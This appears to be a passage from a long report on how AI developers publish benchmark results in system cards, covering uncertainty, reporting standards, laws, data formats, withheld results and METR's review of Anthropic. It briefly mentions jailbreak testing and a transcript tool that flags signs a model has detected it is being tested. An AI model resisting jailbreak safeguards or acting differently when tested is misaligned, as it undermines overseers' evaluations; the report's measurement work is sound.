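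A reader can therefore rebuild the full distribution: 79 tasks solved three times, 6 twice, 3 once and 20 never. This gives a standard error of 3.8 points, while treating the 324 runs as independent would wrongly give 2.3. The same method works for Opus 5, which scored 80.6%. It also solved 79 tasks all three times, but the numbers don't show whether they were the same 79. Without knowing that, an outsider can't calculate the uncertainty in the gap between the two models.

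Printing scores to two decimal places also helps, because readers can work out how many answers were correct. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% over four runs without tools, which is 179 correct answers out of 196. GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.73% is 170 out of 196. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 65.99% matches 97 out of 147 but no whole number out of 196, so the leaderboard probably counted only three runs for that model. Anthropic also warns that the training data may have included some of the papers behind the problems.

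### Exclusions, fallbacks and charts

Anthropic often discloses benchmark changes that readers couldn't otherwise see. It removed 16 of the 1,251 problems in the Legal Agent Benchmark because of faulty data, and states that it identified them before testing, which rules out looking for faults only among the problems its model failed. In ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from a working copy, Anthropic left out 34 of 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the tests. This rule doesn't depend on how any model performed, so it shouldn't favour any of them.

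For Toolathlon, Anthropic also explains why its scores for two older models were more than three points above the public leaderboard's. The leaderboard counted a run as a failure if its harness had produced nothing, which happened in 8 of 324 runs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 11 for Claude Opus 4.8. Leaving these runs out would raise the leaderboard's scores from 71.6% to about 73.4% for Sonnet 5 and from 76.2% to about 78.9% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own scores were 74.7% and 79.9%, and it attributes the remaining difference to chance.

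The treatment of safeguards is harder to follow because it changes between tests. When Fable 5.1's safeguards were triggered during OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored zero on the task. On the HealthBench medical tests, Opus 5 answered instead. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work in 11 runs, and four more runs ended early and counted as failures. The comparison models in that test had no safeguards. Even if Fable 5.1 had passed all four terminated runs, it would have scored 79.0%, still below Opus 5. On ProgramBench with multiple agents, Opus 5 took over at least once in 72% of runs, but for under 1% of all turns. Anthropic discloses each of these rules, but a reader who compares only the scores might assume that "Fable 5.1" means the same system throughout.

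The summary table can also give a different impression from the text. On HealthBench Professional, the text reports 74.2% for Fable 5.1 and 68.9% for Fable 5, while the table reports 62.1% and 63.3%, which reverses their order. Both sets of scores are correct, but those in the table include a penalty for long answers and aren't labeled as such.

For two tests, the scores appear only in charts. One is CritPT-Corrected, a set of physics problems for which Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 of the 71 problem statements. Nobody else can test models on that version unless Anthropic shares it, so the chart is the only public record of scores. The other is DRACO, which tests research reports. Anthropic plots its DRACO scores against the cost per task on a logarithmic axis. It used a different grading model from the original paper because the paper's grader was no longer available. According to the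 paper, the choice of grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the models, so comparing DRACO scores from two developers is of little use unless they used the same grader.

Someone who wants a model to read specialised charts should give it tools. On Chartography, a test with 100 such charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% when it had only the image and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code.

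The section doesn't link to a results file for any test. Anthropic publishes useful supporting material, including the list of websites it blocked during Humanity's Last Exam, and many of the benchmarks are public, so an outsider with enough money could re-run several of the tests. An outsider can recompute scores without re-running the test only in cases like Toolathlon, where the printed numbers are enough.

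Developers also make capability claims outside their cards. Anthropic's November 9 launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), credits the models with designing three working electronic devices, answering two unsolved questions about black holes, and formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Standard errors don't apply to these claims because each describes a single success rather than a score. The proof is the easiest to check, because anyone with the file can run it through a proof checker. The 30-hour figure needs other evidence, such as a log of when the work started and how much people helped.

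### OpenAI's and Google's cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, also mixes tables and charts. In its safety sections, OpenAI uses tables to show how safely the model responds to difficult requests, and charts for high-risk conversations and multi-message attacks. OpenAI discloses that it tested the model without the public version's extra safeguards, so readers can tell that the results describe the model and not the whole product.

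Some of the tables include uncertainty. For a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI prints a 95% confidence interval beside each score. An interval can partly make up for an unstated number of items. If a score p has an interval that extends h either way, the number of independent items is roughly

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / h)²

A score of 95% with an interval from 93% to 97% would imply about 460 prompts. This estimate holds only if the developer used the simple formula for the interval, and it doesn't show whether some prompts were near copies of each other.

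These comparisons are also biased against older models, and a narrow interval would not fix that. OpenAI built its main safety test around requests that its existing models handled badly, and it generated the jailbreak prompts by attacking older GPT models. Suppose two models each fail a tenth of all prompts, but never the same ones. A test made up only of the older model's failures would give it 0% and the newer model 100%, although the two are equally safe overall. OpenAI acknowledges that older models score lower on the jailbreak test partly for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which reduces the risk that Astra had only learned to resist one kind of attack, but the comparison with older models is still unfair.

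OpenAI also warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores in previous cards are generally not comparable. A reader therefore can't trace a trend by comparing successive cards. To show a trend, the developer would have to publish old and new scores from the same version of the test.

Like Anthropic in June, OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes at the top of its card. On September 22, it revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. Readers had relied on the wrong values for almost three weeks, and outsiders might have noticed the error sooner if OpenAI had published item-level results. OpenAI also removed a chart that it considered confusing and added results on newer versions of its alignment tests. A list of changes makes such corrections visible, and would be more useful if each entry gave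 both the old and new values.

Google DeepMind puts some of its methods in separate documents, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This keeps the card short, but the methods are useful only if readers can tell which published scores they apply to. That was unclear for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had two conflicting sets of Terminal-Bench scores.

### What STREAM asks for

Reporting standards aim to reduce the differences between cards, and between tests within a single card. McCaslin and colleagues developed one such standard, STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They point out that developers write these reports under commercial pressure, often with several teams contributing, and that a clear list of requirements can save time and prevent omissions. They also provide model answers for each requirement and a three-page template.

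The first version, from August 2025, has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to; results that would show the capability is present or absent; a sample item and response |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of items; how the developer wrote and checked the grading rules; who or what graded, and how well graders agreed |
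| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards; prompting, tools and other methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none and what else to compare with |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions; what would disprove them; forecasts; time allowed for review before release; disagreements |

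A reviewer gives a card 1 point for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet. Not every criterion applies to every test. Three apply only when humans grade the test and three only when an AI model does, and a developer needs to explain either its human baseline or the lack of one. For an AI-graded test with a human baseline, 23 criteria would apply.

The total score is a weak guide to reproducibility because it weights every criterion equally, so readers should look at the score for each criterion. For example, a card that left out the number of items and the uncertainty would score 21 out of 23, the same as a card that left out forecasts and internal disagreements. Only the second card would let a reader judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance.

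STREAM also has no criterion for publishing results that others can recompute. The closest is a criterion for a single sample item with the model's response. A developer could meet every criterion while reporting its results only as averages. This is understandable for tests related to chemical and biological weapons, where the items may be dangerous, and under STREAM developers can give sensitive details to an independent third party instead. It would be a serious gap in a standard for tests of programming or mathematics. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to other areas would be fairly easy, and anyone who does so could add item-level results to the criteria.

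One of STREAM's most demanding criteria covers which results would show that a capability is present or absent. In its November card, Anthropic reported that graders thought the expert teams' work in one biology exercise would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In the same exercise, 13 of 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results prompted Mowshowitz's complaint that the CB-2 threshold has no stated number. The exercise used human teams, so STREAM's rules for benchmarks don't strictly apply, but a similar criterion would have required Anthropic to state a number or explain why it couldn't.

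### Other standards

Several other proposals overlap with STREAM. EvalCards and Eval Factsheets, both from 2025, are short standard forms for describing an evaluation. Eval Factsheets covers who made a test, what it measures, what it consists of, how it works and how reliable it is. Reuel and colleagues classify both formats, like STREAM, as covering part of what a report should contain but not providing a format for the results of individual runs. Of the 16 projects they compare, only their own covers all six of their categories. That is unsurprising because they chose the categories, but the lack of a format for run data is a real gap.

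Reuel and colleagues also argue against adding more forms, because developers already write system cards and people have rarely adopted new checklists that require them to enter the same information again. The team therefore fills in its records automatically from existing sources and shows which fields are blank, but doesn't give grades. This needs less cooperation from developers than STREAM does, but the software can only collect information published in a form it can read.

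NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a test to reporting the results, and includes advice on measuring uncertainty and sharing the details of an evaluation. Like STREAM, it is voluntary, but it suits ordinary capability scores better because it isn't limited to one kind of danger.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies on 100 indicators, which include training data, computing power and the effects of their products as well as evaluations. The first edition, in 2023, covered whether outsiders could reproduce a company's capability tests. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies, so the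 fall doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. Because the total combines so many subjects, it is also a poor guide to whether anyone could check a particular benchmark score.

### What the law requires

Laws give developers a stronger reason to publish than voluntary standards do, but these laws mainly address catastrophic risk. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

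The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them and document the results for the Commission's AI Office. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each model covering the relevant test results, how they ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and other versions of the model.

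The report also has to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are enough to show what a test looks like, but not to check its score. If a grader made mistakes on 5% of the items, the chance that five random examples would include at least one of those mistakes is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The Code treats adequate sample sizes, statistical significance and reproducibility as signs of a rigorous evaluation, so a regulator can ask good questions about uncertainty. But companies agree to publish a summary of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary only has to describe the results at a high level. The Code doesn't require them to give the public item-level data or confidence intervals.

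California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The law defines these models by the amount of computation used in training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, report the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

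SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary of results must contain, so a developer could satisfy this duty with a few paragraphs that omit the number of test items, an uncertainty interval and any data. The duty doesn't cover claims about programming or mathematics unless the developer uses them in its risk assessment. The ban on misleading statements might matter more in the long run. If a developer left out contrary results and announced that its model was below a danger threshold, a prosecutor could demand the underlying records, which outsiders can't do.

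New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed at the time of signing brought it close to California's law, including requirements to publish safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure, though it did not require them to publish those records.

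## What would a machine-readable release of results contain?

To let outsiders recompute its scores, a developer would have to publish the system card with data files that a program can load. These would be a summary table with one row for each score in the card, an item-level table with one row for each attempt at each item, and transcripts of everything the model read, wrote and did during each attempt.

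The layers differ enormously in size. For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the institute studied nine models that had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. If that was the average length, a full release would look like this:

| Layer | What an outsider could find out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Summary table | What the developer measured, and with which settings | 9 rows, one per model |
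| Item-level results | Whether the score follows from the results, how uncertain it is, and where two models differ | 6,390 rows, 1 or 2 megabytes |
| Transcripts | Whether an attempt deserved its grade, and why it succeeded or failed | 64 million words, about 400 megabytes |

Storing the transcripts is cheap, but nobody can read 64 million words. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that a single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and introduces a search tool called Docent. AISI released a similar tool, Transect, in October 2026. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a third, which uses AI models or text patterns to look for refusals, broken test environments and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. Users can check the tool's findings against examples labelled by people, and should do so before relying on one AI model's reading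 of another's work.

Average scores can hide problems that are obvious in the results for individual items. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, on three older open models and compared the results with HELM's item by item. On one test, the two sets of results had no items in common, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the source data and the same selection procedure now picked different items. On another, HELM's published answers for one model were blank and had scored zero, while the team's run produced real answers and a low but non-zero score.

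### A record for one score

Here is a summary record for a hypothetical result on the 200-question chemistry test from earlier, this time with two attempts at each question:

```
result_id: chem200-modelx-r1
model: examplelab/model-x-2026-11-02
safeguards: off
benchmark: Chem-200
benchmark_version: 1.1
split: all
metric: accuracy
harness: ExampleHarness
harness_version: 2.4.1
temperature: 1.0
max_tokens: 32000
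tools: calculator
items: 200
items_excluded: 0
runs_per_item: 2
unfinished_runs: 12
unfinished_rule: counted as wrong
score: 0.620
standard_error: 0.031
interval_95: 0.560 to 0.680
interval_covers: choice of items and variation between runs
item_results: chem200-modelx-r1-items.csv
item_rows: 400
item_checksum: 9f2c41...
date_run: 2026-11-20
supersedes: none
```

The item-level file might begin like this:

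| item_id | attempt | answer | correct_answer | status | grade | tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chem-001 | 1 | B | B | finished | 1 | 4180 |
| chem-001 | 2 | D | B | finished | 0 | 6022 |
| chem-002 | 1 | | A | token_limit | 0 | 32000 |

A reader first confirms that the file has 400 rows and that its checksum matches the one in the record. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character would almost certainly change it. The grade column adds up to 248, and 248/400 is 62.0%, the published score.

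To recompute the interval, the reader averages the two grades for each item. Suppose the model answered 104 items correctly both times, 40 once and 56 never, so the item averages are 1, 0.5 and 0. Their distances from the overall average of 0.62 are 0.38, 0.12 and 0.62, and the standard error is

√( (104 × 0.38² + 40 × 0.12² + 56 × 0.62²) / 199 / 200 ) ≈ 0.031

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the published interval of 56.0% to 68.0%. If the developer had wrongly treated the 400 attempts as independent, it would have reported a standard error of 0.024, and the reader would have caught the mistake.

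A reader can use the same file to run other checks in a spreadsheet in a few minutes. They can rescore the test without the 12 unfinished runs, or test the grader by comparing the answer column with the correct answers.

### The Every Eval Ever format

Developers can use an existing format, Every Eval Ever. It is a public format and database from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group that also produced Evaluation Cards. Reuel and colleagues took their test results from the database, which contained more than 200,000 results by May 2026.

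Each test run gets a main file in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

| Part of the record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who reported the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether the result came from a test log or a document |
| Model | Exact identifier, and the company or software that ran the model |
| Test software | Name and version of the harness |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit, prompt template, tools and limits for agents |
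| Results | One entry per metric, with the score, its uncertainty and whether lower is better |
| Link to item-level results | File location, checksum and number of rows |

If a release records the harness, the software used to run an evaluation, readers can see why the same model has different scores on the same test. For example, the language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with one harness and 48.8 with another. Every Eval Ever lists both results as valid and shows which harness produced each.

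An optional second file has one line per item, with the question, the reference answer, the model's output, how the software extracted an answer from that output, and the score. It can also include token counts, timings and errors. For agents, each line contains the whole exchange of messages and tool calls, so the file combines the item-level and transcript layers. A developer would do better to also publish a separate table of grades, so that readers can recompute a score without downloading every transcript.

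When someone submits a record, software checks that the required fields are present, that each value has the right type, and that any linked files exist. It also warns about likely duplicates. Because the format has few required fields, a record can pass these checks without giving the temperature, the number of items, the uncertainty or the item-level file. Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that the database could include older results, but that doesn't justify a developer omitting these details from new ones. The checks they list don't include recomputing the score from the item-level file, although a program could do that in seconds.

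### Which "MATH"?

Even a complete record of settings helps little if the reader doesn't know which test the score came from. Reuel and colleagues sort results into five levels. A family is a group of related benchmarks. A composite is a collection published under one name, such as the tests run by Artificial Analysis. The three lower levels are the individual benchmark, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra problems) and the metric (the scoring rule).

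One example is the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a set of competition mathematics problems. The full path lists the family (MATH), the composite (Artificial Analysis), the benchmark (MATH-500), the split ("advanced-math") and the metric (accuracy). MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, so comparing the 0.994 with another model's score on the full set would mean comparing results from different tests.

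The path doesn't show which problems the score of 0.994 covers. The score is exactly 497 out of 500, which suggests that it covers all of MATH-500 and that "advanced-math" is only a label, but it could also be an average over several runs on fewer problems. Stating the number of items and runs would settle this, so the path needs to accompany a record like the one above.

Model names cause similar trouble. Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 models with the most results in their database has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 results) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604). A search for either spelling would miss about half the results. Reuel and colleagues' software maps such variants to one identifier, but merging names can also destroy information. If someone drops the date from a Claude 3.5 Sonnet result, no software can reliably determine which of the two models with that name produced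 it. Only the tester can prevent this, by recording the full dated identifier.

### Describing the test itself

Every Eval Ever describes what happened when someone ran a test. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) introduced a format in May that describes the test itself, so that software can rebuild it. The format puts the problem and the solution in separate files. For MMLU, the problem file identifies the questions, requires every answer to be a letter from A to D, and names accuracy as the metric. A solution file points to that problem file and adds the model, its outputs and its scores. Developers could publish solutions to the same problem file, which would make it clear that they ran the same test.

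The team had an AI agent write these files from five benchmark papers. The files covered 97.4% of the required details on average, omitting only three settings from one paper. A coding agent then built the tests from scratch, using either the file or the paper. It implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly from the files and 90% from the papers.

This is weak evidence that the format works better than a well-written paper. The whole difference came from one brain-scan benchmark, where the agent got 85.7% right from the file and 50% from the paper. On the other four benchmarks, it got everything right from either source. People also gave the agent up to three hints per test, and the team tried only one model on each.

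Rebuilding a test from a description is closer to a re-test than to a re-run. If the new score matches, the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original code, but a mismatch could be the new code's fault, so a developer should still publish its harness and the version number. Test libraries and harnesses change quickly. AISI's library, Inspect Evals, went from version 0.22.0 on September 25, 2026, to version 0.30.0 on November 23.

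### Keeping the files usable

A release needs a data dictionary, a short document that defines every column and every permitted value. In the chemistry example it would explain that a grade of 0 can mean either a wrong answer or an unfinished run, and that the status column tells them apart. Without definitions, people will compare numbers that share only a name. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a good example:

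perplexity = e^(total loss / N)

Some software calculates perplexity per token and some per word. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a per-token perplexity of 5.47 and a per-word perplexity of 8.79, calculated from the same predictions. A reader could easily mistake that gap for a difference between two models.

Items need stable identifiers too. Row numbers are a poor choice because they change when the data is reordered, as happened with the HELM test. Every Eval Ever has an optional code computed from the text of the question and its reference answer, so two testers can match their items even if they numbered them differently. But correcting a wrong reference answer changes the code, so developers should publish a permanent label for each item alongside it.

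Developers should use a short program to draw the card's charts directly from the released file, and release the program too. This would prevent bars from having the wrong height because someone mistyped a number, as may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-5 charts. Anyone could also redraw a chart with different models or a different scale.

When a developer corrects a score, it should publish a second record and leave the first one online. Suppose that in December the developer finds a wrong reference answer for one chemistry item, which the model had answered correctly both times. The total rises from 248 to 250 and the score from 62.0% to 62.5%. If the developer overwrites the file, anyone who had recomputed 62.0% will find that their result no longer matches and won't know why. The second record, "chem200-modelx-r2", should include the date, the reason for the correction and a link to the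 first.

Under Every Eval Ever's rules, nobody may edit the results in an accepted record. The maintainers mark a corrected record as superseded and point to its replacement. They keep faulty records, marked as retracted, so that earlier analyses still work. Nobody had yet disputed a result when Batzner and colleagues described these rules, so the rules were still untested. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* applies the same principle to the whole collection, which it publishes as dated snapshots, making corrections only in later snapshots.

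### Export instead of forms

Developers could agree to all this and still leave the fields blank, as they often did with model cards. The Every Eval Ever database has the gaps that the Evaluation Cards audit found, and others. For about 99% of the results, the database doesn't record which company or software ran the model.

These gaps are probably due more to copying results from papers than to the format. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and nobody can copy a setting that a paper doesn't print. The software that ran the test, however, had those settings. AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect, the institute's open-source harness, writes a log by default for every task it runs. The log includes the settings, the software versions and the result for each item.

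A converter can turn that log into a finished record with one command. Every Eval Ever has converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness, a popular open-source harness. Volunteers have added others for 15 leaderboards and similar sources. A company with its own harness would have to write a converter, but only once.

An automatically exported file can still contain errors. If the lm-eval-harness converter finds no numeric score for an item, it records a score of zero and marks the answer wrong, so a grader crash would look the same as a model failure. The converter also leaves out item-level results unless the user asks for them. Someone at the company should therefore recompute each headline score from the exported file before publishing it.

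People have to fill in a few fields themselves because the information isn't in any log, such as why the developer removed 18 items before the run or that this was the tenth setup the team tried. They will have more time for these fields if software fills in the other thirty.

### Who publishes results, and what it costs

Several outside testers, including METR, already publish downloadable data. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) provides a link below its chart to the data, which anyone may reuse with credit. Epoch AI has also published every prompt and response from the tests it runs itself. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* describes a trial feature that lets people attach result files to any model on the site.

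The leading developers contribute very few results to the database. Google DeepMind supplied 108 of the roughly 228,000 results that Batzner and colleagues sorted by source. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the sources, although the database has thousands of results for their models reported by others.

By the time a developer writes a system card, it has already paid for the expensive part, running the tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that re-running about 230,000 of the database's results would cost around $221,000 with a mid-priced model and an AI grader. That is 96 cents per result, because they assume 1,000 short questions with answers of about 20 tokens. Agent tests cost far more. A single evaluation on CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose agents, cost between $111 and $342 for the systems they list. Item-level files therefore save outsiders the most money on agent tests, which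 they may not be able to afford to re-run.

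## What may a developer withhold, and how can a withheld result still be checked?

Exporting results takes little work, but developers have valid reasons not to publish everything. Published test questions can leak into training data, details of dangerous tests can help attackers, and methods can be trade secrets. Licences may restrict what developers can publish from outside benchmarks, and short release schedules limit the time to prepare material. Each reason justifies withholding only some of the material behind a score.

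### Leaked questions

If someone posts a test's questions and answers online, later models may train on them and recall the answers instead of working them out. A model that can really solve 62% of a test, and has memorised the answers to a random half of it, will score 81%. Nobody can undo the leak, and it spoils the test for everyone else who uses it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that outside evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as unreleased test questions. Transcripts are as risky to release as the questions because they usually quote them.

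A file that contains only anonymous item numbers and grades avoids nearly all of this risk, but it doesn't help outsiders check the result. Suppose a developer numbers the 200 chemistry questions at random and publishes one grade for each, 124 ones and 76 zeros. Anyone could have written an equivalent file from the printed score and the number of items, so the file adds no information.

The file becomes useful when it covers repeated attempts, or several models under the same item numbers. For the two models that scored 80% and 83% on 500 items, the grades reduce to four counts: both models solved 380 items, only the newer one solved 35, only the older one solved 20, and neither solved 65. A reader can use these counts to calculate the uncertainty in the gap between the scores, assuming the items are independent, and no model could use them to answer a question.

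This works only if the file contains nothing more revealing. The chemistry file described earlier also had columns for the model's answer and the correct answer, and the correct-answer column is an answer key. For a private test, the developer has to drop both columns, so outsiders can no longer check the grading.

Labels can also reveal test items. A label made from a software project's name and a bug number identifies the task. Every Eval Ever's optional code, computed from a question and its reference answer, is unsafe for a private multiple-choice test. Someone who had obtained a question without its answer could find the answer by computing the code for each option and checking which code appears in the file. Random labels avoid both problems, as long as the developer keeps the list matching labels to questions private.

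Small tests need more care because even grouped results can reveal individual ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria of the DNA-screening test for 1 of 10 pathogens. If a file grouped the results by pathogen type, and readers knew that only one pathogen was a bacterium, a pass in that group would identify it. If the model made a single attempt at each of ten independent items, the developer can safely withhold the file, because "1 of 10" gives readers the same statistical information.

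### Danger, trade secrets, licences and deadlines

McCaslin and colleagues warn that publishing some details of dangerous-capability tests could help malicious users. The details might reveal a method, or only draw attention to one that works. This risk is a strong reason to withhold the questions, the model's responses and the grading rules of a bioweapons test, and sometimes to withhold which items the model solved. It rarely applies to the number of items, the number of runs or the confidence interval, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary mathematics test.

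Trade secrets are a broader reason for withholding information. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, includes trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse among the things outside access can put at risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information such as compute and training details as commercially sensitive. A rival could learn a lot from a developer's training methods, or from a test like CoBench that contains the company's own code. It would learn much less from grades on a public test of a model already on sale, because it can buy access and run the test itself. What it could learn from a private harness falls somewhere in between.

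A licence may forbid a developer from redistributing a benchmark's questions. It restricts the developer's own results only if its terms cover them, so a developer that cites a licence to justify withholding results should quote the relevant term.

Time pressure is also real, but a deadline justifies publishing a file some weeks after the card, not withholding it for good.

### Attestation

McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestation for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer gives the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the card. McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria most likely to need attestation, but they leave a lot to the developer's judgment, because a developer may use it wherever it reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest. Readers can rely on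 the statement much more if the third party lists the files it received and the figures it recomputed, and states whether the omitted details could change the conclusion.

METR has done similar work on Anthropic's risk reports, which set out the company's case that its models are safe enough to use. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026).

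A later review shows why an outside reader is useful. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) had access to additional private material and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also judged that the evidence in the report did not adequately support the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had published only its agreement, readers would not have learned about these problems or its separate reasons for agreeing.

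An attestation may also not address whether the developer was justified in withholding evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private evidence behind the same report, including internal test suites and the survey, but the reviewers say they did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Commitments, delays and samples

A developer can also prove later that it hasn't changed a file it is keeping private. Before release, it computes

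c = H(r, file)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and r is a long random number. The developer prints c in the system card and keeps r and the file secret. When it eventually releases both, anyone can recompute c. Finding a different file that gives the same code is practically impossible.

The random number r matters because some files are easy to guess. If readers know that a model passed 1 of 10 items, there are only ten possible lists of grades. Without r, anyone who knew the file format could compute all ten codes and find the match.

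Commitments could also establish the date of a registered test plan without revealing an unreleased model. The developer can send the code for its plan to a public registry before testing begins, then publish the plan itself with the card. The registry's date shows that the plan is at least that old. The registry should list every code under the developer's name, to stop the developer from registering several plans and revealing only the most flattering.

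A commitment proves that a file existed when the commitment was made, but it doesn't prove that the contents are accurate. An evaluator who has checked the file against the original logs can vouch for its contents and print the file's code in the attestation. If the file is released years later, readers can use that code to confirm that it is the one the evaluator examined.

This makes delayed publication more credible. A developer can release dangerous or private items once they no longer need to be secret, for example after software companies have fixed the bugs in a hacking test or the developer has retired the test. Trial researchers who promised to share data often didn't, so the card should give a release date along with the code, which would make a missing file easy to notice.

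If even late publication is too risky, the developer can release a random sample. It first publishes a separate code that commits it to each row. An unpredictable number, such as the next lottery draw, then determines which rows it must reveal, so it can't choose flattering examples. If a grader made mistakes on 25 of 500 items, a sample of 60 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mistake, compared with about 23% for the five examples in the EU's Code of Practice. However, releasing the sample makes 12% of the questions public, so they are no longer safe to use in future tests.

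### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important recent test of outside checking is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews.

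METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

| Evidence | METR's access | What the public got |
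|---|---|---|
| Index scores, including unreleased models | Yes | Estimated growth rates and their ranges |
| Key intermediate measures | Yes | A description, with details redacted |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Yes | A description, with details redacted |
| Bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | A description, with details redacted |
| Split of computing power between capabilities and safety | Anthropic dropped the planned check | No finding |
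| The unreleased models themselves | METR did not ask to try them | No tests by METR |

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The report opens with a summary of the redactions, includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and gives Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR admits that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. Still, readers know roughly what is missing and which conclusions depend on it, whereas readers of an ordinary system card often don't know that anything is missing.

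Redactions don't always matter this much. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and explained that none of it had affected the conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions.

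Readers can conclude from the November report that Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster on its own index. METR's main estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public numbers are much better evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling. METR's confidence in "about twice" also rests on evidence that readers can't see.

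The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share, so readers have little reason to prefer 80% to 60%. They also can't judge whether a bottleneck will soon slow progress, because Anthropic redacted that analysis.

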